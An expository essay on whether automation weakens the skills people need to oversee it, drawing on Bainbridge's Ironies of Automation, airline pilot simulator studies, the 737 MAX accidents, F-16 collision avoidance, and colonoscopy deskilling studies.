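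A radiologist reading scans that software has already screened could easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose seven in 1,000 women have cancer, and a certain shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. A woman with the shadow then has about a 7% chance of cancer. If the software clears two-thirds of scans, the rate among the rest is 20 in 1,000, and a radiologist who multiplies the odds by ten from there will get 17%. But if the software never clears a scan with such a shadow, keeping this one adds no information, and the woman's chance of cancer is still 7%.

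The rise in AITIC's recall rate would fit this explanation, but the radiologists also read those scans with the AI's help, which could have raised recalls by itself. In MASAI, Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the same tendency by showing radiologists the risk scores, to make them less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk scans and more alert on high-risk ones. But MASAI's radiologists still read the whole range of scans, so its good results don't show how radiologists would perform if they read only difficult ones.

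A screening programme could restore some of the context by mixing a random sample of cleared scans, unmarked, into the radiologists' pile. This would also help radiologists stay in practice at recognising normal tissue. But it would be a slow way to check the software. Radiologists in PRAIM found about one cancer in every 5,800 scans that the software had classed as normal, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about two. If the software missed cancers twice as often, the sample would contain about four, and the programme could easily mistake the difference for chance.

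## Does automation weaken the skill that control depends on? Aviation and endoscopy

Unlike a radiologist who still reads the scans that software can't handle every day, some people who oversee automation rarely do the task themselves, but their employers expect them to take over when it fails. Critics argue that skill fades without use, so the better the automation, the less useful an expert's right to overrule it. Defenders reply that well-learned skills last for years, and that experts can put the time they save to better use. Pilots have worked with automation for decades, and the most disputed recent evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

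### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the critics' case in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate tasks because they think people are unreliable, she observed, but then leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator ends up with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over if it goes wrong. She gave several reasons to expect trouble with both:

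1. Physical skills fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time spent only watching, the practised operator may handle the controls like a beginner, and can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsiness.
2. Knowledge fades too. People recall quickly only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results.
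3. Good decisions require a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get it, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't.
4. The machine tends to hand over when something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than usual just when they have less.
5. Watching doesn't keep people ready. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.
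6. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person is poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Those who monitored the automated plants of her time had once run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

The sixth reason is less serious when someone can later check who was right, as breast-screening programmes do by counting the cancers they missed. The others matter most when a person has to act within seconds. Bainbridge accepted that a process should shut itself down if stopping is easy and cheap. A hospital can often postpone an examination if its software crashes, but pilots have to keep flying.

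### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They took away different parts of the automation, then introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them.

The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off (the flight director is a display that tells pilots how to move the controls). Yet they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude reasonably well without either. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight:

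| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with one faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings are false | 15 of 16 |

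Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong with their instruments, but many didn't work out what. Five never compared the faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, much as they had on Air France 447 in 2009, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their cognitive skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but inattentive pilots might daydream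 and make mistakes regardless of how much automation they had used.

The experiment also didn't test the same pilots earlier or include a comparison group who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. But its results fit a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. The skills that declined are the ones an expert needs to notice that an algorithm is wrong.

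### When the aircraft overrules the pilot

Pilots need less skill if the aircraft prevents the worst mistakes. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers normally block any command that would stall the plane or roll it past 67 degrees. On the Boeing 777, the controls get heavier near such limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them.

Supporters of fixed limits argue that they let a pilot who is about to hit a mountain pull the stick all the way back at once, without judging how much the plane can take. Others prefer limits that pilots can override, because designers can't foresee every emergency. They often cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, roughly twice the load the plane was designed to carry in normal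 service, and landed safely.

The same accident also shows what can go wrong when pilots monitor an autopilot. After an engine lost power, the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could, and the captain failed to notice that the plane was rolling over. Two years earlier, Bainbridge had warned that automatic control could hide a developing fault in this way, and had written that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

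Fixed limits depend on correct sensor readings. In 2008, false readings led the computers on a Qantas A330 to push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first this had no effect. On Air France 447, the computers stopped protecting the plane against a stall when the speed readings became unreliable. The pilots then had to prevent a stall themselves, which they had rarely needed to do in an Airbus.

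In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots could legally and physically overrule the automation, but they still lost control of the planes. A program called MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. If the pilots brought the nose back up, the program could push it down again. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS shortly after take-off. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the plane crashed soon afterwards, killing all 189 people on board.

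Before the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, pilots had instructions to cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. The crew did so, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel and bring the nose back up. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Skill still made some difference. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same plane had the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor and landed safely. American investigators also thought the Ethiopian crew's handling of the plane had contributed to the second accident. But practice at hand flying would not have taught the Lion Air pilots about a program they had never heard of. Boeing added training, but it also changed the program to compare two sensors,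 act only once per event, and never push harder than a pilot could pull.

The US Air Force introduced an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters in 2014. It takes control more completely than MCAS did, but has a much better record. The system compares the plane's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and gives back control within seconds. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn. By 2021 the Air Force had credited it with saving at least nine aircraft and ten pilots.

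Pilots can override the collision avoidance system, and its designers put staying out of pilots' way ahead of preventing every possible crash. That seems to have helped it gain acceptance. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided needless interventions, whether its manoeuvres resembled what they would have done, and whether training had shown them that it worked. In a 2017 survey, the same research group found that novice pilots trusted it about as much as experienced ones but were more prone to complacency. These studies measured opinions, so they don't show whether pilots take more risks with the system or override it when they shouldn't.

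The collision system reverses the roles that worried Bainbridge, because the machine backs up the human. The pilot flies the plane almost all the time and so stays in practice. The system operates near the top of the old ten-level scale of automation, but only for a few seconds, and it doesn't get worse at a task from performing it rarely.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like one. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

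*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 with the three months after. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors continued to do many examinations without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

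| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-percentage-point fall in detection during unaided examinations would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.0089), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, but these were too rare for the study to detect a modest difference.

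The last row is harder to explain. Doctors using the software found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have got worse, and the software may have made up only part of the loss. But something else that changed at the centres could have lowered detection rates both with and without the software.

Critics suggested several such changes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The count covers only diagnostic examinations, which weakens this objection. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed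 capacity for patients on the waiting list, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. But the switch to these patients means that the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers didn't measure.

Part of the fall could also be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. Among the five female doctors the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and among the 14 male doctors it fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%.

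Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for the software's box to appear may search less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

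If the effect is real, it also makes the trials that support the software harder to interpret. These trials compare examinations with and without AI, often by the same doctors over the same period. In Poland that comparison would have shown a gain of 2.9 percentage points, from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, even though both rates were below the doctors' rate before the software was introduced.

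### Studies that found no loss

A before-and-after study at four centres can't settle the question, and two later studies suggest the opposite. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. This time the researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

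| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Half of the experienced doctors got worse and half got better.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The margin of error is wide enough to allow a fall of about five percentage points in their detection rate, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The study also didn't count growths under 5 mm, which might be the ones that less attentive doctors miss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the different results, that the loss is temporary. They tested doctors after the software was removed, while the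 Polish doctors were still switching between days with it and days without.

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) counts against that explanation, because its doctors also switched between working with and without AI. Their hospital installed the software in half of its examination rooms, and the study followed 4,712 matched patients over three years. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software was installed seemed to get better even without it, while the others stayed about the same.

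The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this evidence robust, but acknowledges that it comes from one hospital and a research team that included the software's developers. The doctors might also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some loss of skill. The editorial wrongly adds that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

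*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on doctors' skills after AI was introduced. With the Norwegian and Japanese results included, the evidence for a general loss of skill in colonoscopy looks weak. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the medical evidence as a "contested first signal", which seems about right. In reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own findings hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

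Stronger evidence of harm comes from people who are still learning. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise a coding agent. They had learned less from the task rather than lost a skill they already had. This supports Bainbridge's concern about the generation that never does the work by hand.

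Using automation for many years may also cause experienced people to forget their skills. The same article reports a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm stopped using it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. Three months of colonoscopies are too few to show whether ten years of using AI would have a similar effect.

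### Whether the lost skill matters

Losing some skills does no harm. In The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, the physician Robert Wachter points out that many doctors would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope, as doctors once did, and nobody minds. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that if software reliably spots adenomas, doctors may reasonably spend less effort spotting them and more making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

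The comparison with the stethoscope works only for tools that don't need checking. A stethoscope doesn't make diagnoses that could be wrong. As another doctor in the New York Times article replies, AI needs long-term human oversight because developers train it for a particular moment and the world then changes. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided will have trouble noticing when new equipment makes the software miss them. How much skill a hospital should preserve therefore depends on how much it relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

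### Unaided practice and its cost

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impractical, she recommended simulators. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a simple simulator, but they need an expensive, realistic one to learn fast reactions, and no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies. Her final irony was that the most successful automation may need the largest training budget, because its operators get the least practice on the job.

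The pilots in the simulator give some support to her warning about unfamiliar faults. Those who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may train pilots on a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare them for others. They recommend that pilots practise navigation and diagnosis more often, possibly on cheap computer-based simulators, for which they cite good evidence. They are less confident that pilots can learn to watch reliable automation more closely.

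Medicine has few tested ways to keep doctors' skills from weakening when they use AI. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution" yet. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and recording separately how doctors perform with and without it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a cancer clinic where AI drafts radiation treatment plans. Staff there said they had become slower at planning without it, and one doctor made at least one plan a week by hand to keep in practice.

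The Polish study casts doubt on whether AI-off days would solve the problem. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If their skill declined, regular practice didn't prevent it, but if they had only become less attentive when working without the software, they may have needed feedback on their results more than practice.

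When doctors practise on patients without AI, they are likely to miss some adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic with 1,000 patients switched the software off for 100 of them, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. If this practice completely prevented a six-point drop in the unaided detection rate, and the software broke down for another ten patients, the practice would benefit less than one of those ten. Breakdowns would have to affect about 135 of the 1,000 patients before the practice prevented as many missed detections as it caused.

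Practicing without the software might also improve doctors' detection when it is on. If it raised detection by one percentage point among the 900 assisted patients, nine more of them would have an adenoma found, enough to offset the detections lost among the unassisted patients. Nobody has yet measured whether practice has this effect. Fewer detections would also be lost if the software adds less than the trials suggest, as several observational studies have found, but then the clinic would have less reason to use it.

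Hospitals can avoid most of this drawback where doctors can practise without affecting a patient. A doctor can plan a radiation treatment by hand and compare it with the AI's plan before the patient receives a dose, or search a recorded colonoscopy for growths that other doctors have already found. This practice takes staff time, but patients still get the benefit of the software.

Students may need a different remedy because they have no skill to preserve yet. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better on mathematics practice problems than students who had no AI, but did worse than them once the help was removed. An AI tutor designed to guide students through the work largely avoided this harm. A hospital could similarly have trainees mark what they see before the software shows its boxes.

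For experienced doctors, software could work as it does in the F-16 and intervene only after the person has had a chance to act, as the safety net in German breast screening already does. In colonoscopy, the software could wait until the doctor had moved past a growth before pointing it out. Doctors would keep searching for themselves in every examination, and patients would still benefit from the software. But this approach wouldn't save doctors time, because they would still do the whole search first.
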